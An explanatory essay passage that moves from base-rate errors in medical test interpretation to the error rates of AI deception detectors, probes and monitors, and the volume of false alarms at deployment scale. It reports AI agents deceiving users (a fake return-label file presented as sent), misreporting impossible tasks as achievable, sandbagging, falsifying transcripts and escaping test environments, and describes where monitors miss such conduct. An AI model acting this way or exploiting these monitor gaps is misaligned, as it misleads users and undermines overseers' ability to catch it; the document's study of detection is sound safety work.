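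Their most informative experiment kept the original wording but raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 40%. Students who assumed that half of the people tested were ill would answer 71%, while those who took the false-positive rate to be the share of *positives* that are false would subtract it from 100% and answer 60%. Fifteen of the 25 students said 60%, and one said 71%. Unclear wording therefore explains some of the errors, but few of these students seem to have made a sensible assumption about who takes the test.

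### Why people say 95%

The 40% experiment suggests that people mistake the chance that a healthy person tests positive for the chance that someone who tests positive is healthy. Meehl and Rosen's colleagues made the same kind of mistake with sensitivity.

In 1982 David Eddy described a woman whose prior probability of cancer was 1% and whose mammogram was positive. The test had a sensitivity of 79% and a false-positive rate of just under 10%. The correct posterior is about 8%, but in an informal sample about 95 of 100 doctors put it at around 75%. Boumans reports that when Eddy asked them why, they said they had assumed that the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray was about the same as the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes the same confusion in later research, where clinicians who were shown the figures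 as conditional probabilities were right only 10% of the time.

Kahneman and Tversky's more general explanation was the *representativeness heuristic*, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. In one of their experiments, people read a personality sketch of a graduate student called Tom W. and judged which subject he was likely to be studying. They went by how well he matched their stereotype of students in each field and ignored how many students each field had. The heuristic explains these judgments well, but it is hard to see what a positive blood test could resemble. Cosmides and Tooby, citing Tversky and Kahneman, say that resemblance cannot explain the answers to the Harvard question.

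When asked how probable a hypothesis is, people may also judge how strongly the evidence supports it instead. Cosmides and Tooby mention the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's suggestion that people asked for the probability of a single event may think they are being asked to weigh the evidence, as a juror does. If so, leaving out the base rate is not a mistake, because the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, does not depend on it.

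In 2016, Katya Tentori, Nick Chater and Vincenzo Crupi used the same material to ask people how probable a hypothesis was and how much the evidence affected it. Judgements of impact were more accurate and more consistent over time than judgements of probability, and they predicted the direction of the errors people made about probability. People's sense of how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis therefore seems to influence how probable they say it is.

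This could explain why answers to the Harvard question are too high, but not why so many are exactly 95%. With a false-positive rate of 40%, the likelihood ratio is at most 2.5, which gives someone judging the strength of the evidence no particular reason to answer 60%. Someone who has swapped the two conditional probabilities gets 60% by subtracting 40% from 100%. The swap is therefore the better explanation for this question, although support may well matter more where people have no convenient number to subtract.

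### Starting from the wrong base rate

In practice, doctors usually have to supply the base rate themselves. Morgan and colleagues described four ordinary patients to practitioners and asked for the probability of disease before and after a test. A panel of doctors used published research to work out the correct range for each probability.

| Disease and test | Before: median answer | Before: evidence | After a positive: median answer | After a positive: evidence |
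|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Every estimate in the table is too high, including those from before the test. Comparing each practitioner's two answers shows what likelihood ratio the practitioner was in effect using. For the urine culture the median was 9, exactly what the evidence supports. These practitioners had typically given the result about the right weight and went wrong because they started at 20% when the true figure was 1% or less. (The patient in this example had no pain or difficulty urinating, and some practitioners may have been estimating the chance of bacteria in the urine, which is not the same as an infection that needs treatment.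 But 71% of them said they would give antibiotics after a positive culture.)

In the mammogram answers, practitioners overestimated both the starting probability and the likelihood ratio, but most of the error came from the starting probability. Their median likelihood ratio was 44, while the evidence supports 13 to 33. Yet a practitioner who started from the correct 0.25% and used a ratio of 44 would have reached only 10%, not 50%.

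These practitioners had a base rate in mind, but it was wrong, so "neglect" is a poor description of what they did. Teaching them Bayes's theorem would not correct this mistake, but a laboratory might correct it by printing the base rate beside the result.

### Counts instead of percentages

When people do have the right figures, they handle them better as counts. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed this in 1995 with *natural frequencies*, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines as frequency counts that preserve base rates. Its example is a mammogram with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%, for a group in which 1% of women have breast cancer. As natural frequencies, these figures become:

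- Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 9 of those 10 test positive.
- Of the 990 women without breast cancer, about 89 also test positive.

A reader can see that 9 of the 98 positives, or about 9%, are true. Saying that 90 of every 100 women with cancer test positive, and 9 of every 100 without it, would help much less. Those are counts too, but they make the two groups look the same size, so the reader still has to account for the base rate.

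In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments, people with no statistical training used correct Bayesian reasoning for up to half of their answers when they saw counts. Cosmides and Tooby got even better results by rewriting the Harvard question:

| Version of the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 12% |
| Percentages, with the terms explained | 36% |
| The same, but asking "how many out of how many?" | 64% |
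| Counts, but asking for a percentage chance | 56% |
| Counts, and asking "how many out of how many?" | 76% |
| The same, with students marking the ill and the positive on a grid of 100 squares | 92% |

The grid version used a base rate of 1 in 100 because 1,000 squares would not fit on the page. Nine students got the second version, which used percentages, right. Seven of them left their working on the page, and all seven had converted the percentages by imagining a group of people and counting. The only student whose notes showed an attempt at Bayes's formula answered 99.905%.

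Cosmides and Tooby took these results as evidence that the human mind evolved to reason about counts of events. But counts may help simply because they leave less arithmetic to do and make it obvious which people belong to which group. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, a conference summary of 30 papers by McDowell and Jacobs (2016), found that counts had less of an advantage when both formats came with visual aids, or when the problem was in a shortened form that needs fewer steps. That fits the simpler explanation but does not rule out the evolutionary one, and the practical advice is the same under both.

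### How many people still get it wrong?

The Stanford results were unusually good. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites the full meta-analysis that McDowell and Jacobs published in 2017, in which an average of 4% of people solved such problems when they saw probabilities and 24% when they saw natural frequencies. Natural frequencies multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between seven and eight, but about three people in four still failed with them.

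Weber and colleagues found that many people given natural frequencies turned them back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation. Others may lack the basic arithmetic. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave both natural frequencies and probabilities to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. This could be one reason Stanford students did so well.

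The wording of the question can also mislead people. In one of Cosmides and Tooby's versions of the problem that used counts, 28% of the students answered "1 in 1,000". They may have read "how many people who test positive will have the disease?" as "how many people will test positive *and* have the disease?", for which 1 in 1,000 is correct.

Manrai and colleagues want future doctors to learn statistics instead of calculus, which they will seldom use. That is sensible, but it won't help patients who are getting results now. These experiments all measure whether people can work out the probability that a positive result is correct, but a laboratory that knows the base rate and the error rates can calculate it for them.

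### Writing the report

Robert Matthews, a science journalist and visiting professor of statistics, presents a screening result in a way that a laboratory could copy. In *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (Significance, 2025), he imagines 1,000 women, of whom 5 have breast cancer. The screening test finds about 4 of them and gives about 100 false positives, so about 4% of the positives are true. He gives the test's likelihood ratio alongside these counts. A woman who tests positive can see from the counts that she probably does not have cancer. She can also see that the test was still worth taking, because it multiplied her odds of having cancer by 8.5 and a follow-up test can multiply them again.

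Matthews also passes on a rule of thumb from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng for people who do not have exact figures. If the base rate is lower than both the false-positive rate and the share of true cases that the test misses, a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right. To see why, write π for the base rate, f for the false-positive rate and m for the share of cases missed. If π < f and π < m, then

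π × (1 − m) < f × (1 − π).

The left side is the share of the population who are true positives, and the right side is the share who are false positives. Unlike Meng's rule, the break-even rule covers a test that never misses a case. Matthews gives the example of a warning sign that came before every major earthquake. Most of its alarms would still be false unless its false-positive rate were below the chance of a major earthquake striking a city in any given week, which is far less than 1%.

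A good test report should name the group its base rate comes from, since a patient with symptoms belongs to a different one. It should give the counts of true and false positives in the named group, state what share of the positives are true, and explain what happens next. The doctor's copy should also give the likelihood ratio, so that a doctor who knows more about the patient can start from a different prior.

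Here is a report for the randomly screened patient in the running example. It assumes that the second test has the same error rates as the first and that the two tests' errors are independent.

> Your screening test was positive. Most people with this result do not have the disease, but you should have a second test. Out of every 10,000 people screened without symptoms, about 510 test positive, of whom roughly 10 have the disease and 500 do not. Your chance of having it is therefore about 2 in 100, up from 1 in 1,000 before the test. If you have had a rash or a fever, please tell your doctor now, because your chance may be much higher. We would like to test another blood sample by a different method. If the second result is negative, your chance falls back to about 1 in 1,000, and you will not need treatment. If it is positive, your chance rises to about 1 in 4, and we will offer you a biopsy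 to find out for certain. We do not recommend any treatment before then.

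## How well the error rates of AI deception detectors are known

A laboratory can write a report like this one because it knows its test's error rates and the base rate. AI developers would like equally clear information about deception by language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to forward an email with a return label attached. The attachment was unreadable, so the agent wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. Researchers have published error rates for some detectors of this kind of behaviour, but those rates come mostly from staged tests, and it is often unclear which staged cases are really deception.

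### Probes and monitors

A language model computes thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word it processes. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. Most probes multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a score. A *monitor* is a second language model that reads what the first one wrote, sometimes including its written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, and rates how suspicious the text is. For both, as with the polygraph, a positive result is a score above a threshold that the researchers choose.

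Much of the current work builds on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The researchers give a model the same factual statement twice, first telling it to pretend to be an honest person and then a deceptive one. They train the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the end of each statement, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. The aim is to detect an intention to deceive, whether or not the statement is false.

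In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used GPT-5.5 Pro as a monitor. They gave it another model's transcripts, including the chain of thought, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 its confidence that the other model had lied. They counted a rating of 8 or more as a positive.

Detectors also differ in what they are meant to find. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. Zhang and colleagues also count leaving out a known problem or describing it evasively, so of the two groups' probes, only theirs are meant to catch a misleading report made up entirely of true statements.

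### Published error rates

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. They intended the threshold to flag 1% of a model's replies to everyday requests. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had calibrated the threshold on individual words and word pieces instead of whole replies. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test, down from 96%. The correction must have raised the threshold, so the original one presumably flagged more than 1% of everyday replies.

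Hollinsworth and colleagues trained more complex probes on about 163,000 labelled conversations. One test used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal that only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor reading them could not have told the lies from the honest denials. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

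For Zhang and colleagues' agents, a probe caught 56.8% of deceptive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The last column of the table shows how probable deception would be after a positive if 1 case in 1,000 were deceptive:

| Detector and test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, role-playing, as published | 96% | 1% | 96 | 8.8% |
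| The same, with Cooney's correction | 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 6.8% |
| Hollinsworth's probe, hidden goals | 94% | 3% | 31 | 3.0% |
| Zhang's probe, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 28 | 2.8% |
| Zhang's probe, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 19 | 1.9% |

None of these ratios is close to the 999 needed at this base rate for a positive result to be as likely right as wrong, and most of these tests are too small to show that a detector's false-positive rate is below the required 0.1% or so. One of the tests that Hollinsworth and colleagues use has 700 runs of an AI agent. Even if all 700 runs were independent and honest, and the detector flagged none of them, the rule of three would show only that the false-positive rate is below about 0.4%.

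The 1% figures also come from easy cases, in which a model answers everyday requests. A detector may flag far more honest replies when the conversation is about secrets or conflicts of interest.

### What a high AUROC leaves out

Papers on deception detectors usually summarise performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the same measure as the polygraph committee's accuracy index. It measures how often a deceptive case scores higher than an honest one. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold or the base rate, but the positive predictive value depends on both, so the AUROC alone is not enough to calculate it.

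Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in what share of their positives are true. For example, two imaginary detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.95. The first scores 90% of lies above every honest reply, and its scores for the other 10% are distributed like its scores for honest replies. The second scores 5% of honest replies above every lie and the rest below every lie. With a threshold just above the highest honest score, the first detector catches 90% of lies and all its positives are true. The second can't catch any lies without also flagging at least 5% of honest replies, so its likelihood ratio is at most 20. If 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie, at most 2% of the second detector's positives are true.

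The probe that Zhang and colleagues tested has an AUROC of 0.979, but at the stricter threshold its likelihood ratio is almost the same as the blood test's in the running example. Raising a threshold usually makes positives more credible, but here it made them less credible, because it removed half of the false positives and two-thirds of the true ones.

It is hard to say whether probes or monitors are better in practice. In a test where researchers told agents to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's, Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.7% for their best probe and 97.7% for the best monitor that could not read the agent's reasoning. Probes also need much less compute. But the detector with the lower AUROC could still have the higher positive predictive value at the very low false-positive rates that matter for rare deception.

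### Honest replies that trigger a probe

Natarajan and colleagues tried the Goldowsky-Dill method on a different model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. The AUROC ranged from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.984. It was 0.518 for *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported more than 0.96.

Many of the false positives were harmless fiction. One other came from a prompt that told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model told the truth when asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the probe flagged its answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

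They did better by training each probe on a more specific instruction, such as one about concealment or lying under pressure. Picking the best of 16 such probes for each test raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they picked it after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe using half of the data, it was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time.

Other work suggests that some probes detect the instruction to deceive instead of the deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that one family of probes responds to a deceptive prompt even if the model then answers correctly. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers inserted replies that made no claim and so could not be lies, but probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. Such a probe can have very high measured sensitivity if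 every lie in the test follows an instruction to lie, but it may be of little use when nobody has told the model to lie.

False-positive rates also vary between models. The simplest way to detect a lie is to ask a model whether it has some hidden behaviour. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four behaviours it had not been trained to have, 17.5% to 20% of its answers were false confessions. For two newer Qwen models, the rate was 2.5% or less.

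### What would make a case a true positive?

To measure sensitivity, researchers need cases they know are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have suitable ones. Their paper focuses on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Whether a case qualifies depends on what the model believes and wants, which researchers can only infer from its behaviour.

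Role-play is one source of doubt about these error rates. In a widely used test called MASK, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security breach. When the President asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK counts the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was deceiving anyone.

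The choice of label can greatly change a detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 role-played lies and 1 of 100 ordinary honest replies. If the role-played lies count as deception, its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%. If they count as fiction, all 200 replies are honest, so the false-positive rate is 45.5% and the test provides no information about sensitivity.

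Similarly, researchers can train a model to answer incorrectly whenever the user's name is Alice, but the model may not be trying to mislead her. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether the dog changes tactics when its owner is obviously sceptical. Researchers can run similar experiments on models, but they have to do so for each kind of behaviour.

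A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was making an honest mistake, and a lie detector should not flag the claim.

Some labels are wrong. One test uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model gives the right one when the question seems harmless. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the answer key, and its judgments differed from the key for 34% of the supposed lies. The reviewing model may also have made mistakes, but if it was right and those answers were honest, a perfect lie detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 66%.

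Even a few wrong labels make it impossible to verify a very low false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong, which is low for the field. But if 0.74% of the "honest" cases in a test set were really lies, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.74%, more than seven times the break-even rate for a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

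### Workarounds and their limits

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labelling problem and think all are useful but none is enough. One is to look for knowing falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. Researchers then do not have to establish that the model meant to mislead anyone, but they still need to know what it believed, and it is unclear whether a character's lines in a role-play should count as falsehoods.

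A second method is to label a case as deceptive if the model's chain of thought reveals a plan to deceive. This is fairly reliable for current models, but it mislabels as honest any deception that the model does not put into words. It also favours monitors that read the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues used such labels and acknowledge that this bias partly explains why their monitor did best.

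Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it, but they have to check that the model holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. To test the belief, they gave the models tasks such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The two base models acted on the trained belief in 60% and 78% of such tasks. An earlier model from another group, supposedly trained to believe that the user was a woman, assumed a man in 23% of its answers.

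Studying deception in natural settings avoids some of the artificial prompts, but real cases have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in those settings at all. The last option is to hope that detectors that work on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that they might, but object that nobody can check without examples of strategic deception, and the lack of such examples is the original problem.

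### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that most studies of strategic deception use explicit instructions or strong guidance. Error rates measured on instructed lies may not hold for lies that a model tells without instructions.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this directly with Llama 3.1 70B. He collected responses to explicit instructions to deceive, and responses to scenarios that gave the model only an incentive to do so. He reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing:

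| The probe's training data | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.980 | 0.934 |

The score therefore fell from perfect on instructed deception to 0.893 on spontaneous deception. That is still much better than guessing, but it doesn't determine how likely a positive is to be true. The score is compatible with a sensitivity of 79% and no false positives, or with a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 21%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, every positive would be true in the first case and fewer than 1 in 200 in the second.

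The probe transferred much worse when it had to classify the kind of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly identified 99.5% of the honest responses in the spontaneous set, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

Luikham's "spontaneous" deception was also fairly artificial. One language model wrote the scenarios and another labelled the responses. When he checked 120 labels by hand, he agreed with 85% of the fabrication labels and 82% of the omission labels. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the results come from a single model and the labels are this noisy.

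Cooney and colleagues found larger drops for lies that they had trained into models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 for models prompted to lie and 0.52 for models trained to lie. The accuracy of a probe that reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. But the Goldowsky-Dill probe also did no better than chance when a prompt told a model to keep the user's gender secret, so it seems to detect this kind of lie poorly whether the researchers produced it by prompting or by training.

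The 94% sensitivity that Hollinsworth and colleagues report comes from a setting like this one, so some probes can detect such lies. Their probes were larger and trained on much more varied data. But researchers had deliberately given the models hidden goals, and a goal that arises by accident during ordinary training might leave different traces.

### Test sets that are half deception

A detector's positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call *precision*, depends on how common deception is, so it would not carry over to a new setting even if the detector's error rates did. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models software tasks with impossible requirements, such as proving from a few tests that a program has no defects. They counted a response as deceptive if the model recognised the problem but presented the task as achievable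 anyway. With no added reward or pressure, 49.88% of responses were deceptive. When users openly asked for help in misleading other people, the models helped 64.29% of the time.

These figures measure how the models behave in scenarios designed to bring out deception. They are useful for comparing models, but not as the base rate for ordinary conversations. In many other test sets, half the cases are deceptive because researchers want equal numbers of deceptive and honest cases.

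Suppose that someone ran a detector with a sensitivity of 94% and a false-positive rate of 3% on the responses to the impossible tasks. Its precision would depend heavily on which model wrote them:

| Responses | Share that are deceptive | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.83% | 99.7% |
| All seven models | 49.88% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5, under pressure to succeed | 55.00% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5, without pressure | 2.50% | 45% |
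| A hypothetical population with 1 deceptive response in 1,000 | 0.10% | 3% |

A paper could accurately report that this detector had a precision of 97% in tests on all seven models. But a developer who expected the same precision in everyday use could find that 97% of the positives were false.

Liu and colleagues tested two *guard models*, which screen users' requests before another model answers them, but did not test a detector on the models' responses. One guard model, Qwen3Guard, blocked 79 of 180 English requests for help with deception and 13 of 100 harmless requests. So 86% of the requests it blocked were for help with deception, but if only 1 request in 1,000 were of that kind, the share would be about 0.3%. The share might be higher in practice, because the harmless requests were chosen to look unsafe, and a guard model would probably block fewer ordinary ones.

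## Alarms from detectors run over millions of AI interactions

A developer can run a deception detector over everything its model writes for users, which for a popular chatbot means millions of interactions a day. At that scale, even a detector much better than those in the published tests can raise thousands of false alarms.

### One day of alarms

Suppose a model has 10 million interactions a day, 1 in 100,000 of them is deceptive, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day, the detector catches 90 of the 100 deceptive interactions and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 alarms are true, so the positive predictive value is about 0.9%.

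The detector's likelihood ratio is 900, compared with 19 for the blood test, but the odds against deception are 99,999 to 1. Most alarms would be true only if the false-positive rate fell below about 1 in 111,000. To show this by the rule of three, the developer would have to run the detector on about 333,000 interactions known to be honest and get no alarms.

A second check is more practical. It has to cover only the 10,090 alarms, so it can be much slower and more expensive than the detector. Suppose that it also has a sensitivity of 90%, that its false-positive rate is 1%, and that its errors are independent of the detector's:

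| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Deceptive interactions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Detector and second check | 81 | 100 | 45% | 19 |

If a person takes five minutes to read an alarm, the remaining 181 take about 15 hours, whereas all 10,090 would take about 840 hours. Reviewers are also less likely to start ignoring alarms, which Axelsson feared, if nearly half of the alarms they read are real.

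As with repeated blood tests, a second check helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If it wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, 1,000 false alarms remain, and only 7.5% of the remaining alarms are true.

### Is the model disposed to deceive?

A developer wants to know both whether a particular interaction was deceptive and whether the model is disposed to deceive, meaning that it will occasionally do so in ordinary use. The 0.9% applies only to the first question.

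Ten thousand alarms a day are not evidence that a model deceives people, because a model that never did would set off about as many. A model that deceives in 1 interaction in 100,000 would set off only about 90 more, and only that excess is evidence of deception.

On any one day, chance can easily hide a difference of 90, because the number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 100. Even if the developer knows the false-positive rate exactly, a count of 10,090 is only 1.5 times as probable if the model deceives at that rate as it is if the model never deceives. More data solves this problem, because over 100 days the difference grows to 9,000 while the standard deviation grows to only 1,000.

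More data doesn't help if the developer has the false-positive rate slightly wrong. If the rate is really 0.1009% instead of 0.1%, a completely honest model will set off about 10,090 alarms a day, however long the developer counts. The total therefore cannot settle whether the model deceives unless the developer knows the false-positive rate to within about 1% of its value. The margin comes from dividing the true alarms by the false ones:

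base rate × sensitivity / false-positive rate = 0.00001 × 0.9 / 0.001 = 0.9%.

To measure the false-positive rate this precisely, the developer needs about 10,000 false alarms, which takes about 10 million interactions that the developer knows to be honest. The developer cannot use ordinary traffic from the same model and assume that all of it is honest, because any deception in it would raise the measured rate by the amount the developer is trying to detect.

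The problem is much easier if the developer counts only the alarms that pass the second check. An honest model would produce about 100 of these a day and the deceptive one 181, so the developer could tell the two models apart even if its estimate of the false alarms were off by a fifth.

### Reading a random sample of alarms

The developer can also estimate the number of deceptive interactions without knowing the false-positive rate, by having reviewers read a sample of the alarms. If they pick 1,000 of the 10,090 alarms at random and can tell which are true, they should find about 9 true ones. That implies about 91 true alarms in all and, since the detector catches 90% of cases, about 100 deceptive interactions that day. The estimate is rough because of chance in the sampling, with a 95% interval from about 46 to 190, but the interval excludes zero, which was not possible using only the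 total number of alarms.

A small sample can miss the deception altogether. If the reviewers read 300 alarms, they have about a 7% chance of finding no true ones. If they find none, they can conclude only that fewer than 1% of alarms are true, by the rule of three, which still allows for about 100 true alarms a day. Finding none in 1,000 would lower that limit to about 30 a day.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of false alarms, a sample of 1,000 alarms will produce about 10 false confirmations along with the 9 correct ones, and the developer will again need a precise error rate, this time for the reviewers, to tell an honest model from a deceptive one.

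A sample of alarms also gives no information about the deception that the detector missed. In this example, 10 deceptive interactions are among almost 10 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer who picked unflagged interactions at random would read about a million for each deceptive one found. The developer has to estimate sensitivity another way, usually from staged cases.

### What one verified case adds

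Suppose reviewers read all the alarms and require evidence so strong that they wrongly confirm only 1 false alarm in a million. If the model never deceives, they have about a 1% chance of confirming any alarm that day. If it deceives in 1 interaction in 100,000, they will almost certainly confirm at least one of the 90 true alarms, unless they are very bad at recognising them. A confirmed case therefore favours "this model sometimes deceives" by about 100 to 1, whereas the count of 10,090 alarms favoured it by only 1.5 to 1.

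A confirmed case is also informative about the model's other interactions, because all copies of a model run on the same *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and so tend to act the same way in the same circumstances. An agency that catches one spy, by contrast, learns little about its other employees. The developer can check whether the model's behavior recurs by running the interaction again. If the model deceives in 200 of 1,000 reruns, the developer has what Popper called a reproducible effect, and the evidence no longer depends on the detector.

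Known cases are also useful for testing detectors. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, replayed a small set of internal settings in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, using a new monitoring system. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the actions, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody has counted the interactions these incidents came from, so the number does not give a rate. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved.

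Verifying a case can be difficult because reviewers have to judge what the model believed and may not be able to trust the record of what it did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Even a well-verified case shows only that the model deceives in some circumstances, and the developer still has to count how often those circumstances arise.

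### OpenAI's figures for deception in ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI published rates of flagged deception in the *system card* for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model. A monitor read the chains of thought from a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an older model, and about 2.1% of those from the reasoning version of GPT-5. On a separate set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall, at 84%.

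It would be a mistake to conclude that 81% of the flags on real conversations were right, because precision depends on how common deception is in the set. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the share of GPT-5's responses that were deceptive for any assumed false-positive rate, if the sensitivity of 84% carries over:

| Assumed false-positive rate on real conversations | Share of responses that were deceptive | Share of flags that were right |
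|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 1.0% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 2.0% | 0.1% | 5% |

All three rows fit a flag rate of 2.1%, so that rate alone doesn't show whether most flags were true or nearly all were false.

The comparison between the two models is more robust. If the monitor's error rates were the same for both, the false positives largely cancel when one model's rate is subtracted from the other's, and the share of deceptive responses fell by a little over 3 percentage points in every row of the table. But the error rates may have differed. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that GPT-5.5 produced more "fabricated facts" than its predecessor. It suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations had created false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other.

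### Monitors for coding agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its staff use and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Severity 4 is for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses these ratings to compare GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model wrote the next turn in 54,218 coding tasks that company staff had given to earlier models, while another language model simulated the tools. The monitor gave a rating of 3 or more to 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The GPT-5.5 card reported a severity-3 rate of only 0.01%, but it used different tasks and an earlier version of the monitor, which tracked fewer kinds of misbehaviour.

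If the two models were equally likely to set off the monitor and the flags were independent, a split as uneven as 34 to 73 would be very unlikely. But the monitor may have been less sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour, because it relies on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If both models misbehaved severely 81 times and there were no false positives, the monitor would produce these counts by catching 90% of Sol's cases and 42% of Astra's. A drop in sensitivity that large seems unlikely, since Astra also did better in tests of whether it respects restrictions, but a smaller drop could account for part of the difference.

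Severity 4 is a small real-life example of alarms for a very rare condition. OpenAI says the monitor has only given this rating in synthetic tests or as a false positive, so every severity-4 alarm on real traffic so far has been false. If the plans that warrant this rating are rare enough, a good monitor would have the same record, so the record doesn't show that the monitor is bad.

To measure sensitivity, OpenAI had the monitor rate 21 real internal transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, ten times each. The monitor gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of these ratings. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69% of the time. The 97.6% is less precise than it looks because it comes from only 21 transcripts, and people had presumably found those because they were noticeable.

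At the time of the GPT-5.5 card, people mainly reviewed the transcripts that the monitor rated 3 or 4. With Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal use of the model with tools. Alarms page staff, who can stop the work. A similar system covers customers' use of Astra with tools.

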